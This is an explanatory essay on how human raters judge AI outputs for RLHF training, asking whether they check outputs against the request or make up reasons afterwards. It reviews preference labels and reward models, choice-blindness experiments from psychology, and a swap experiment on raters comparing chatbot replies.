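# Do human raters check AI outputs against the request, or justify whatever they are shown?

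## How people rate AI outputs, and what checking would look like

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgements. A person reads a request and two or more outputs a model wrote in reply, then records which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and use them to adjust the model so that it writes more outputs like the ones people chose. They also compare finished models by counting how often people prefer one model's outputs to another's. A *rater* is anyone who makes these judgements, whether a worker on a crowdsourcing site, a hired expert, or a user asked by a chatbot to pick between two replies.

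A rater could check whether an output does what the request asked, or could take a liking to the output, approve it, and come up with reasons only when someone asks for them. Both ways of judging can leave exactly the same record, so finding out which one raters use takes some care.

### From a choice to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training method, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use the reward model to score new outputs from the language model and train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. Human raters see only a small sample of what the language model writes, and the reward model is used in their place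 for the rest.

A well-documented case of the second step comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The worker could also indicate how strong the preference was. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. The instructions asked workers to fact-check specific claims, although the researchers did not expect them to do much of it.

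The public dataset from this work is HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"). It contains roughly 169,000 pairs of replies, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), with one reply in each pair marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Several later experiments on raters take their texts from it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the longer form OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the output failed to follow the instruction and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. They then ranked the outputs from best to worst. The reward model learned from the pairs in each ranking, which number 36 for a ranking of nine outputs. Marking a constraint as broken therefore affected the reward model only if it also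 changed the ranking.

A *preference label* records only which output the rater judged better. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst typically has the request, the candidate outputs and this label. Some tasks also ask for a reason, but the usual training procedure doesn't use it. The reward model takes in a request and an output and returns one number. Its training, generally with the Bradley–Terry model, pushes the number for the chosen output above the number for the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The rater's choice between them doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. The reward model has to infer that from many other comparisons.

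Lambert points out that the output labelled "chosen" is only the better of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns against reading them as ground truth. AI models now supply some of these labels in place of people. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of human and AI labels for the latest models, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

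### One request, four raters

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model to describe a desk lamp. The request gives the lamp's details, including its $45 price, and requires a description under 150 words that contains no brand names and states the price. The model returns two outputs. The polished output is 120 words of good advertising copy with no brand names, but it leaves out the price. The plain output meets every requirement, but its sentences are flat and slightly clumsy.

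A *requirement* here is one condition that an output either meets or fails. Anyone with the request can check whether the output meets it, and sometimes a computer program can too. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. Developers can make a preference pair for this request without a rater by prompting a model once with the constraint and once without it, then marking the poem that meets the constraint as better. Many requests have no requirement this definite. OpenAI's contractors tagged about 26% of the requests used to train the InstructGPT reward model as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones.

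Four raters now compare the two lamp descriptions.

Maya checks the requirements one at a time, finds no price in the polished output, and chooses the plain one. She writes, "The other one leaves out the price."

Tom reads both outputs, enjoys the polished one and chooses it without noticing that the price is missing. He explains that it is "engaging and well written".

Ruth sees that the price is missing. But she earns a fixed sum per comparison, the form has no box for individual requirements, and the polished output is much nicer to read, so she chooses it and writes "engaging and well written".

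Omar likes the polished output from its first sentence and chooses it. When he has to give a reason on the form, he looks again, sees that there is no price, and writes that a description is better without one because customers will find the price elsewhere on the page.

Maya is *checking* when she compares the output with the requirements and bases her judgement on the result. Omar is giving an *after-the-fact justification*, a reason that did not produce his judgement. In the data, though, Omar looks the same as Tom and Ruth, because all three voted for a lamp description without a price. Recruiting more people like them would only add votes on the same side. Error that leans in one direction like this is called *systematic error*, and averaging over more raters does not cancel it.

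### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a rater noticed the failure, whether the failure changed the label, and whether the rater's stated reason was the real one. The four raters show that the answers can differ.

Maya and Ruth both noticed the missing price before they chose, Omar noticed it only afterwards, and Tom never did. Ruth's case is *covert detection*, which means noticing a mismatch without reporting it. Someone who had only the labels and the written reasons could not tell her from Tom. The difference doesn't affect the reward model, since Ruth and Tom gave the same label, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants better labels, because Tom still has to notice the problem and Ruth already has.

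A vote for a defective output does not prove that the rater overlooked the defect, because a preference label records which output is better overall. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, were told to "use your overall judgment". If the plain output had run to 400 words and named two brands, Maya could have counted the missing price against the polished output and still chosen it. A vote for the plain output does not prove that the rater checked for a price either, since a rater who simply dislikes advertising copy would pick it without looking for one.

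One way around this is to ask about errors separately. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error in the same outputs, including failure to meet any formatting or length requirements in the request. Comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how much each type of error that the second group found lowered the first group's scores.

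The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. A person can also have a good reason that plays no part in the belief. Omar's point about the shop's page may well be a good reason, since plenty of shops show the price beside the description, but he had made his choice before he thought of it. A rough test is to take the reason away by telling Omar that the price will appear nowhere else on the page, and see whether he changes his label. If he keeps it and gives a new explanation, the old one was probably not the real reason for his choice.

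Omar may believe the reason he gave. People often believe the reasons they construct, and may adjust their opinions afterwards to match. Even a sincere, accurate reason doesn't show that a rater checked the output. Tom did choose the polished output because it was well written, but he never compared it with the request.

### Changes of mind and vague requests

A rater can excuse a missing price without doing what Omar did. Suppose Maya rereads the request and finds an attached sketch of the web page, with the price in large type above the description. She might reasonably decide that the polished output meets the owner's purpose and choose it after all, and her written reason could be identical to Omar's.

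Maya's reason for excusing the missing price came from the request and could change her label, and she would also excuse the omission in a badly written output. Omar may excuse it only in the output he already likes. An experimenter could test this by moving the omission, so that the plain output lacks the price and the polished one has it. If Omar now complains about the missing price, he made up his earlier reason to defend the output he liked. A rater who thinks of a reason after choosing may still be checking, provided the reason could still have reversed the choice.

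A judgement that a rater forms on the spot can still be sound. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across different wordings of a question, from three things that look like them in the data. A *constructed preference* is one that a rater assembles during the task from whatever stands out. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. The third is a measurement artefact, which comes from a fault in the task itself. Few people have settled views on lamp descriptions beforehand, so Maya has to construct a preference just as Omar does, but she builds hers from the requirements before she commits to it.

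Some requests contain no requirement that a rater can check. If the shop owner had written only "describe this lamp nicely", no output could fail by leaving out the price, and raters could properly choose on style. OpenAI told its contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the contractors could still misread what a user meant, because they had not written the requests themselves. Raters can also interpret broad standards such as "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All of them could check conscientiously and still disagree. Disagreement over a vague request is therefore poor evidence that anyone skipped a check, and studies of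 checking work better with definite requirements, such as including the lamp's price.

### What checking and justifying predict

Researchers can't directly observe how raters form judgements, so they study the process in four ways. They swap the output a rater chose for the one the rater rejected, then ask the rater to explain the choice (failure to report the switch is called *choice blindness*). They plant errors in outputs to see whether raters catch them. They also record what raters read and ask them to make the same judgement again later.

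| Evidence | If raters check | If raters justify afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped choices | Raters object, or give reasons that fit the output they originally chose | Raters defend the output now on the screen and cite its details |
| Planted errors | The error lowers the rating, and raters can name it | A fluent output keeps its rating; raters miss the error or excuse it |
| Reading behaviour | Raters consult the request while comparing outputs, and read far enough to test each requirement | Raters settle on an output early and seldom look back at the request |
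| Repeated ratings | The same label returns, for the same reason | Labels drift with presentation or mood, and new reasons accompany them |

These predictions can fail because the swap test also depends on memory. In Wu's version, the rater compares two replies side by side, and on some trials the next page shows only the rejected reply, labeled as the one the rater chose. Wu then sorts the raters' written reasons by whether they report the swap, draw on the reply originally chosen, draw on the reply now on the screen, or are too general to trace. A rater who picked the plain lamp description because it gave the price should be puzzled to see a reply without one. But the original choice is no longer on the page, so a careful rater who has forgotten its wording will look like a justifier. A rater who chose purely on style may still catch the swap by remembering a phrase.

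Studies that plant errors come closest to answering the question, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Hosking and colleagues planted an especially obvious error by showing raters an output that the same model had written for a different request. A rater who spots this mismatch is paying attention, but might still miss a smaller error, such as a missing price.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read by blurring all the text on the page, so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. They counted a part of the page as reread when a rater left it and came back for at least a second. They asked for the rater's reason only after the choice. A rater who returns to the request might be checking a requirement, but de Langis and colleagues note that rereading can also come from indecision. Similarly, a rater may skip words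 out of carelessness, or because one output is so plainly worse that the rest is not worth reading. A rater who can keep three requirements in mind can also check them without rereading the request.

Repeated ratings are the least useful way to tell the two accounts apart. Tom would probably choose the polished output again next month, because his taste for good prose is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so gives consistent answers to the wrong question. Inconsistent ratings are stronger evidence, at least where the requirement is definite and the outputs differ clearly on it. The polished output omits the price in both sessions, so a rater whose label flips between them was probably not deciding by the price.

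## Choice blindness experiments outside AI

The swap test comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for half a century about whether people know why they make the choices they do. Much of that argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes a study where interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

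Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern with words. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, memorising them raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

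Those explanations could be true for some of the students. If 10% would have named Tide anyway, then the word pair did not influence about half of those who named it, and nobody can tell which half. The stockings experiment has a similar problem, because some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair wherever it lay. To show that a particular person's stated reason did not produce their choice, an experimenter needs a case in which that reason cannot be the right one. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work experimentally.

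### Swapping the chosen face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up. On six trials, the participant then had to explain the choice.

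On three of those six trials, the 7th, 10th and 14th, the photograph showed the face the participant had just rejected. The experimenter had hidden a copy of it behind the chosen picture and used a sleeve to cover the original while sliding the copy across. The exchange took about two seconds.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked. The others reported 46 of the remaining 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong with the choice as a report. In an interview afterwards, they asked increasingly pointed questions and let anyone who voiced a suspicion pick out the suspect pictures. These later identifications raised the total to no more than 26%, even though the researchers included people who also picked out pictures that had never been swapped. They then described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants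 who had shown no suspicion. Among those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed.

Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those given after a swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. They were also about as long and contained no more laughter. Some participants praised a feature that only the face in their hand had. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* quotes one who liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Other participants described the face they had originally picked, such as one who mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Many gave reasons that would suit either face.

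The remark about the earrings is clearly an after-the-fact justification, since the man cannot have chosen the first woman for earrings she did not have. Johansson and colleagues also suggest, more radically, that if people explain swapped and real choices in the same way, they may make up their reasons for real choices too. The similarity between the explanations is weak evidence for this, because anyone asked what is attractive about a face can look at it and answer, whether or not they picked it. Their answer may describe their taste quite accurately.

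### Reversing people's opinions

Because few people have much at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, the same laboratory, at Lund University in Sweden, tried the swap on other things. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one, then switched the contents of the containers before asking them to sample their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

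The experiment closest to rating text concerned moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came away when participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard. When they turned back to the first page, some of their ratings were next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that this should be permitted.

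The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter first restated the opinion on the page, beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that".

Participants objected to 41.3% of the reversals straight away, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. People with stronger opinions on a statement objected more often, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

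These figures are harder to dismiss than the ones for faces, since participants had just read the altered sentence aloud and the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate. But the restatement may have added to the effect, because a stranger was telling participants that they held the reversed opinion, and their own pen marks seemed to support this.

### What people prefer after a swap

Accepting a swap can change what a person likes afterwards. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then showed them all the pairs again without swaps. People picked their original choice again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. After swaps they had not detected, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally turned down more than half the time.

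The figure for undetected swaps probably overstates the effect, since people may be more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference to begin with. Comparing all swapped trials with all normal trials largely avoids this problem. Familiarity could also explain the effect, because people who have to defend a face spend longer looking at it. In a second experiment, the researchers openly handed some people the face they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These people picked their original choice again 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who had gone through a swap. Looking longer may have had some influence, but believing they had chosen the face, or explaining why, influenced people more.

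In at least one experiment, the change in preference did not last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their explanations. Later in the session, they rated each face separately. The researchers measured how much higher each person rated chosen faces than rejected ones, in units of that person's usual spread of ratings. Among the 25 people who completed a follow-up about two weeks later, this gap was initially 0.68 when they had only made a choice, 0.91 when they had also explained it, and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped face. At the follow-up, the three gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55.

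The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 involved no deception. People who explained a choice they had really made came to favour it more strongly, at least for the rest of the session. They also saw the chosen face again while typing, so explaining the choice may not account for the whole rise. But if something similar happens to raters, asking them for reasons could influence their later judgements.

### How much forgetting explains

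The most ordinary explanation for a missed swap is that the participant forgot their original choice. Participants who have no reason to suspect a trick are not being irrational when they explain the option they are shown.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested whether false feedback damages people's memory of their original judgement. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, from 1 to 10. The computer then showed participants each face again with their rating, but changed three of the ratings by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of these changes.

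After a short break, the researchers revealed that some ratings had been false and asked participants to recall the originals. Participants gave exactly the right number for 46.2% of the altered ratings and 45.8% of the unaltered ones. They gave the false number less than 3% of the time. They did not recall the original significantly better when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it. Their answers drifted a little towards the false rating, but it had clearly not replaced the original.

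Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have rated the faces afresh. A person with stable tastes would arrive at the same number without remembering anything. Even participants who could recall a rating when asked may not have had it in mind when a false one appeared. The experiment is evidence against the idea that swaps erase memories, but it doesn't rule out that some people never stored the choice firmly or didn't think to consult their memory.

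When people keep track of a choice, the movement they made can apparently count for more than the option they were aiming for. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse of choice blindness. Participants confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action.

### People who notice and say nothing

All the detection rates so far depend on people speaking up. In most of these studies, nobody told the participants to report mistakes, because that would have revealed the manipulation. Some of the apparent blindness could therefore be covert detection, like Ruth's.

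One hint of this is that participants can report a swap after an experiment without having objected during it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) swapped a single choice, between two classroom chairs, for 87 German high-school students. About 10% objected in their written explanations, but about 56% identified the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

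Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how often people notice a swap without saying so. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, over 30 trials. After a pause of two and a half seconds, the screen showed their supposed choice, which in eight trials was the photograph they had rejected. It stayed there for five seconds before they had to explain it, which gave them time to notice a swap and the researchers time to measure their pupils. At the end, the researchers revealed that there had been swaps, and participants went through a sheet of all 30 pairs and marked the ones they thought had been swapped.

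Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. On the sheet afterward, they correctly identified 83.3% of the swaps they had not reported, and each wrongly marked fewer than one unswapped pair on average. The ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight.

Grassi and colleagues asked people why they had not reported every swap. Those who had reported some swaps but not others mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that something had gone wrong with the experiment. Of the ten who had reported nothing, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps and then calmly explained why the picture was the better one.

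The pupil measurements support the same conclusion. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and the participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after a normal trial, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers could not tell reported from unreported swaps by pupil size.

This evidence suggests that people who make up a reason are not always deceiving themselves. The man with the earrings seemed not to know that he was defending a face he had rejected. Many of the participants in this experiment apparently did know, and made up a justification afterward because someone had asked for one.

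### How far the objection reaches

The result was much weaker in the second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original study. They reported 59.8% of the swaps at once, but later identified only 29.4% of the rest, so they may really have missed most of the swaps they didn't report at first.

The 29.4% figure is hard to interpret because participants forgot some swaps they had noticed. On the sheet, they identified only 52.7% of the swaps they had complained about aloud, so a low score doesn't show that they noticed nothing. They also wrongly marked 8.7% of the unswapped pairs, which suggests roughly how often they would mark a swap they had never noticed. If they remembered silently noticed swaps as well as reported ones, a rough estimate from these figures is that they noticed a little under half of the unreported swaps. Saying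 something aloud probably makes it easier to remember, so the true share is probably higher.

The sheet can also overstate how many swaps people noticed at the time. People knew there had been swaps when they filled it in, so someone could look at a pair, see that they clearly preferred one picture, remember explaining the other, and work out that the pictures had been swapped. Grassi and colleagues accept that such later inference may have affected the answers. It would be fairly easy with distinctive colour photographs.

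Pupil size does not depend on memory or honesty, but there are few measurements for the swaps where it matters most, those that participants neither reported nor later identified. The first experiment had only 23 such swaps, with usable pupil data for 16 of them. Pupils were slightly wider on these trials, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The second experiment had 48 such swaps, and the widening was clearer. Even so, a wider pupil is a sign of surprise or effort, and a person might react this way without being aware that the picture is the wrong one.

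The Lund researchers had considered covert detection well before this. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson and colleagues point out that questionnaire scores for the wish to please did not predict who would report a swap. They also cite early data in which pupils widened for detected swaps but not for undetected ones. According to Grassi and colleagues, the later report of that eye-tracking study did find widening on unreported swaps, which the researchers attributed to mental effort. The pupil evidence now favours some kind of reaction to unreported swaps, but researchers disagree about whether the person is aware of it.

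Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants in their two experiments noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report, with 83.3% for photographs and 29.4% for faces. The average doesn't transfer directly to the card trick, because a person holding a physical photograph can't think they pressed the wrong key. They might instead doubt their memory or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter.

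### Why detection rates vary so much

| Study | Choice | Swaps reported at once | Reported or identified by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements on paper | 41.3% | 47.2% |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 16.9% | 75% of people mentioned a problem |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Classroom chairs on a screen | About 10% | About 56% |
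| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs on a screen | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 59.8% | 71.7% |

The number of swaps accounts for part of the spread in detection rates. People who have caught one swap start looking for others, so an experiment with eight swaps gives them more chances to become suspicious than an experiment with one or three. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants (24.4%) reported the first swap, which is much closer to the original 13% than the overall rate of 56.4% is. On the sheet afterwards, 31 of the 41 identified the first swap.

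The evidence is mixed on whether people miss more swaps between similar options. Johansson and colleagues found that how alike two faces looked made no difference to detection, and Sauerland and colleagues found the same for the chairs. Grassi and colleagues compared pairs by how close their average beauty or attractiveness ratings were. This made no difference for photographs, but participants reported fewer swaps between faces with similar ratings. Facial expression also made a difference in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), where students detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces and only 17.8% between sad ones.

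Confidence is a more consistent predictor of whether people report a swap. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report one when they had felt sure of their choice. Taya and colleagues found the same once a participant had caught a first swap. But confidence was only weakly related, or unrelated, to whether Grassi's participants could identify a swap later, so it may affect people's willingness to speak up as much as their ability to notice. Several participants said the two pictures were so similar that they had just picked one, and a person in that position loses little by accepting the other.

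The evidence on whether the setting matters is mixed. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic in food and drink, describes the original effect as stronger with a live experimenter than on a screen. But Taya and colleagues found that people using a computer noticed swaps nearly as rarely as in the original experiment, and Sauerland and colleagues found that children aged 7 to 10, choosing between toys in front of an experimenter, objected to at least half of the swaps. Viewing time has a more consistent effect. In the original experiment, people who could look at the faces for as long as they liked caught more swaps than those who had two or five seconds.

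### Noticing, reporting and giving reasons

The rate of spoken objections is a minimum for how often people notice a swap. In the original experiment, the true figure is above 13%, but nobody can now say how far above. None of these tasks asked participants to monitor what they received, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to detect them. The low rates measure how seldom people challenge an outcome when they have no particular reason to distrust it.

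The finding about reasons is more secure because it holds whether or not participants noticed the swap. Even if they were playing along, they fluently explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found no difference in confidence or detail between these explanations and those for real choices. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of how someone reached a decision.

People may still have some insight into their decisions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the usual reading of the stocking experiment confuses the causes of a decision with the process of making it. On this view, a shopper could truthfully describe comparing the fabrics without knowing that position had been the deciding factor. The participants who described the smile of the woman they had actually chosen were also reporting something true.

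The main difficulty in applying these results to people who judge AI outputs is that almost none of the tasks had a right answer. The faces did not have to meet any requirement, so a person who shifted from one to another made no identifiable error. An AI output can contain such an error, for example when a lamp description leaves out a price the request asked for. Wu's experiment with AI replies comes closer to that situation, since the rater at least has a text to read.

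## A choice blindness experiment on raters of AI text

In March 2026, Wu tried the swap on people comparing chatbot replies. The experiment is part of *Aligning to Illusions*, which also tests AI judges and measures how deliberately flipped labels affect reward models.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants had to be fluent in English, use a desktop computer and have an approval rate of at least 95% on the site. Each person judged 20 pairs of replies, drawn at random from 300 pairs that Wu had selected from HH-RLHF. No reply was longer than 500 characters.

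After half of the raters' choices, a new page appeared within a second. It showed a single reply beneath the words "You selected this response as the better one" and prompted the rater to give a reason. Raters could not paste text, and the software checked that they had written enough varied English. Each rater saw ten of these pages, six with the reply they had chosen and four with the one they had turned down.

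Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none. That rate is slightly below the lowest in the older experiments, even though two in five of the pages asking for a reason were false, which gave raters plenty of chances to become suspicious. Wu puts the share of unreported swaps at 91%, with a confidence interval from 86.2% to 94.2%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because all 18 reports came from 11 people and the four swaps each person saw are not independent. A larger sample would still be unlikely to change the finding that few raters report swaps.

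### What the written reasons referred to

Wu had language models compare each written reason with both replies and decide which one it described.

| What the reason matched | Swaps | Share | Example from a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| It named the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
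| The reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither reply in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The rater who wrote about Columbus was looking at a reply that did not contain those details. They were in the reply the rater had picked a moment earlier. The stated reason fits the original choice and may well have produced it, which is almost the reverse of the man who praised a stranger's earrings. The rater may have noticed the mix-up and explained the original choice anyway, or may never have looked closely at the page. Someone who has just compared two replies can say why one seemed better without rereading it.

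The rater who praised the list of steps is a much better example of after-the-fact justification. The reply shown after the swap had a list and the chosen reply did not, so the list cannot have been the reason for the choice. Wu found 42 reasons of this kind, in about a fifth of the swaps. They are the best evidence in the study that people who rate AI text sometimes do what Omar did with the lamp description. Among reasons that the coders could trace to one reply and that did not mention the swap, 62% fitted the reply the rater had actually chosen.

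A rater who gives a reason borrowed from the page hasn't necessarily forgotten the choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each step. Afterwards the specialists remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's talking points when justifying those decisions, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Some may have found the agent's arguments convincing, in which case they were reporting their real reasons. Wu's raters could not have been persuaded in this way before they chose, but they could have remembered their choice and still written about whatever was on the screen.

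The remaining 71 reasons are too vague to support either account. A rater could write "Good response" after a careful comparison, a guess or a swap the rater noticed but didn't mention. Raters also wrote 300 reasons for choices that Wu had not swapped, but the four categories cover only the swapped trials. Coding those 300 reasons would show whether raters were just as vague about their real choices, in which case the swap did not cause the vagueness. It could also show how often the coders match a reason to the wrong reply by mistake. That could happen fairly often, since Wu's filter only required the two replies in a pair to differ by more than a tenth of their text.

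The boundaries between the categories are not very firm either. Four language models first classified the reasons, and a manual check changed three cases. Three more models then re-examined only the reasons that seemed to fit the reply on the page, and moved 13 of them to other categories, four on a split vote. That category must have held about 55 reasons, or 27.5% of the swaps, before the audit left 42. Wu did not have the other categories audited in the same way, so any reasons there that belonged with the 42 would not have been moved.

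The headline figure of 91% therefore covers several kinds of behaviour. Wu shows that raters gave the swapped reply's merits as their reasons in 21% of cases. In 34.5% they explained the choice they had actually made, which is hard to call blindness to that choice, although they may have missed what was on the page. What raters were doing in the rest of the unreported swaps can't be determined.

### A strict rule for detection

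Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the reply on the page was not the one they had selected. Criticism of the reply did not count. The coders would mark a rater as having *confabulated* (made up a reason without realising it) even if the rater wrote that the reply they had supposedly selected was unhelpful and missed the point.

There is a sensible argument for the rule. Both replies in a pair can be bad, and a rater might well complain even about the one they picked, so counting every complaint as a detection would have inflated the detection rate. But a rater who criticises a reply has not made up a reason for preferring it, so "confabulated" is the wrong word for what they did. It also poorly describes the remark about Columbus.

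Grassi and colleagues used a broader criterion, counting an explanation as a report if it referred clearly and explicitly to the original choice, even if the participant did not complain. If all 69 of Wu's reasons of this type met that standard, the reporting rate would rise from 9.0% to 43.5%, close to the 41.3% that Hall and colleagues found for moral opinions. Some would not, because a reason can fit the chosen reply without referring to it explicitly. A rate comparable to the one for photographs probably lies between 9.0% and 43.5%, so the lower figure is not good evidence that people are much worse at keeping track of text than of pictures.

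Two language models applied Wu's rule separately and agreed on every case. This suggests the coding is reliable, since explicit complaints are easy to spot, but it doesn't show whether the raters noticed more than they wrote. Wu acknowledges that having people check some of the harder judgements, about which reply a reason matched, would increase confidence in them.

### Reasons to stay silent

A rater who noticed a swap had to volunteer this in a box meant for something else. This method can miss many swaps that people notice, as with the adolescents who rarely objected to a swapped chair but often identified it later. Wu also gave raters a questionnaire at the end and coded the answers by the same strict procedure.

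The lack of an easy way to report swaps is probably not the only reason Wu's raters reported so few. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues asked 77 students to explain their choices between faces by clicking one of seven buttons, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". The seventh button was "I chose the other card". Students used it for only about one in five swaps, and for fewer than 5% of the trials without a swap.

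The students' opinion of the experimenter made more difference. Halfway through, a fake Windows error interrupted the task for some of them, and an actor playing a researcher came in to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, students reported 44% of the next swaps, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there was no error. The difference had largely disappeared by the last swap. Marchant and colleagues then ran the task online with 442 people from Prolific and changed only the welcome message. People reported the first swap more often when the message suggested an inexperienced team than when it suggested an expert one, but they did not report later swaps more often.

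Marchant and colleagues propose that a swap produces a faint sense that something is wrong, and that people speak up only when that sense passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely they think a mistake is and what they could lose by mentioning it. Wu's raters had been told outright which reply they had selected, and had no particular reason to think the software was faulty. Speaking up may also have seemed a risk to their approval records, which have to be good for workers to get into studies like this one. A rater in that position could easily decide that they had misclicked and carry on.

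In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) secretly reversed some of the answers that 56 people in Buenos Aires had given on a paper questionnaire about their political opinions. Participants noticed 40% of the reversals they had to justify, and every time they assumed the mistake was their own.

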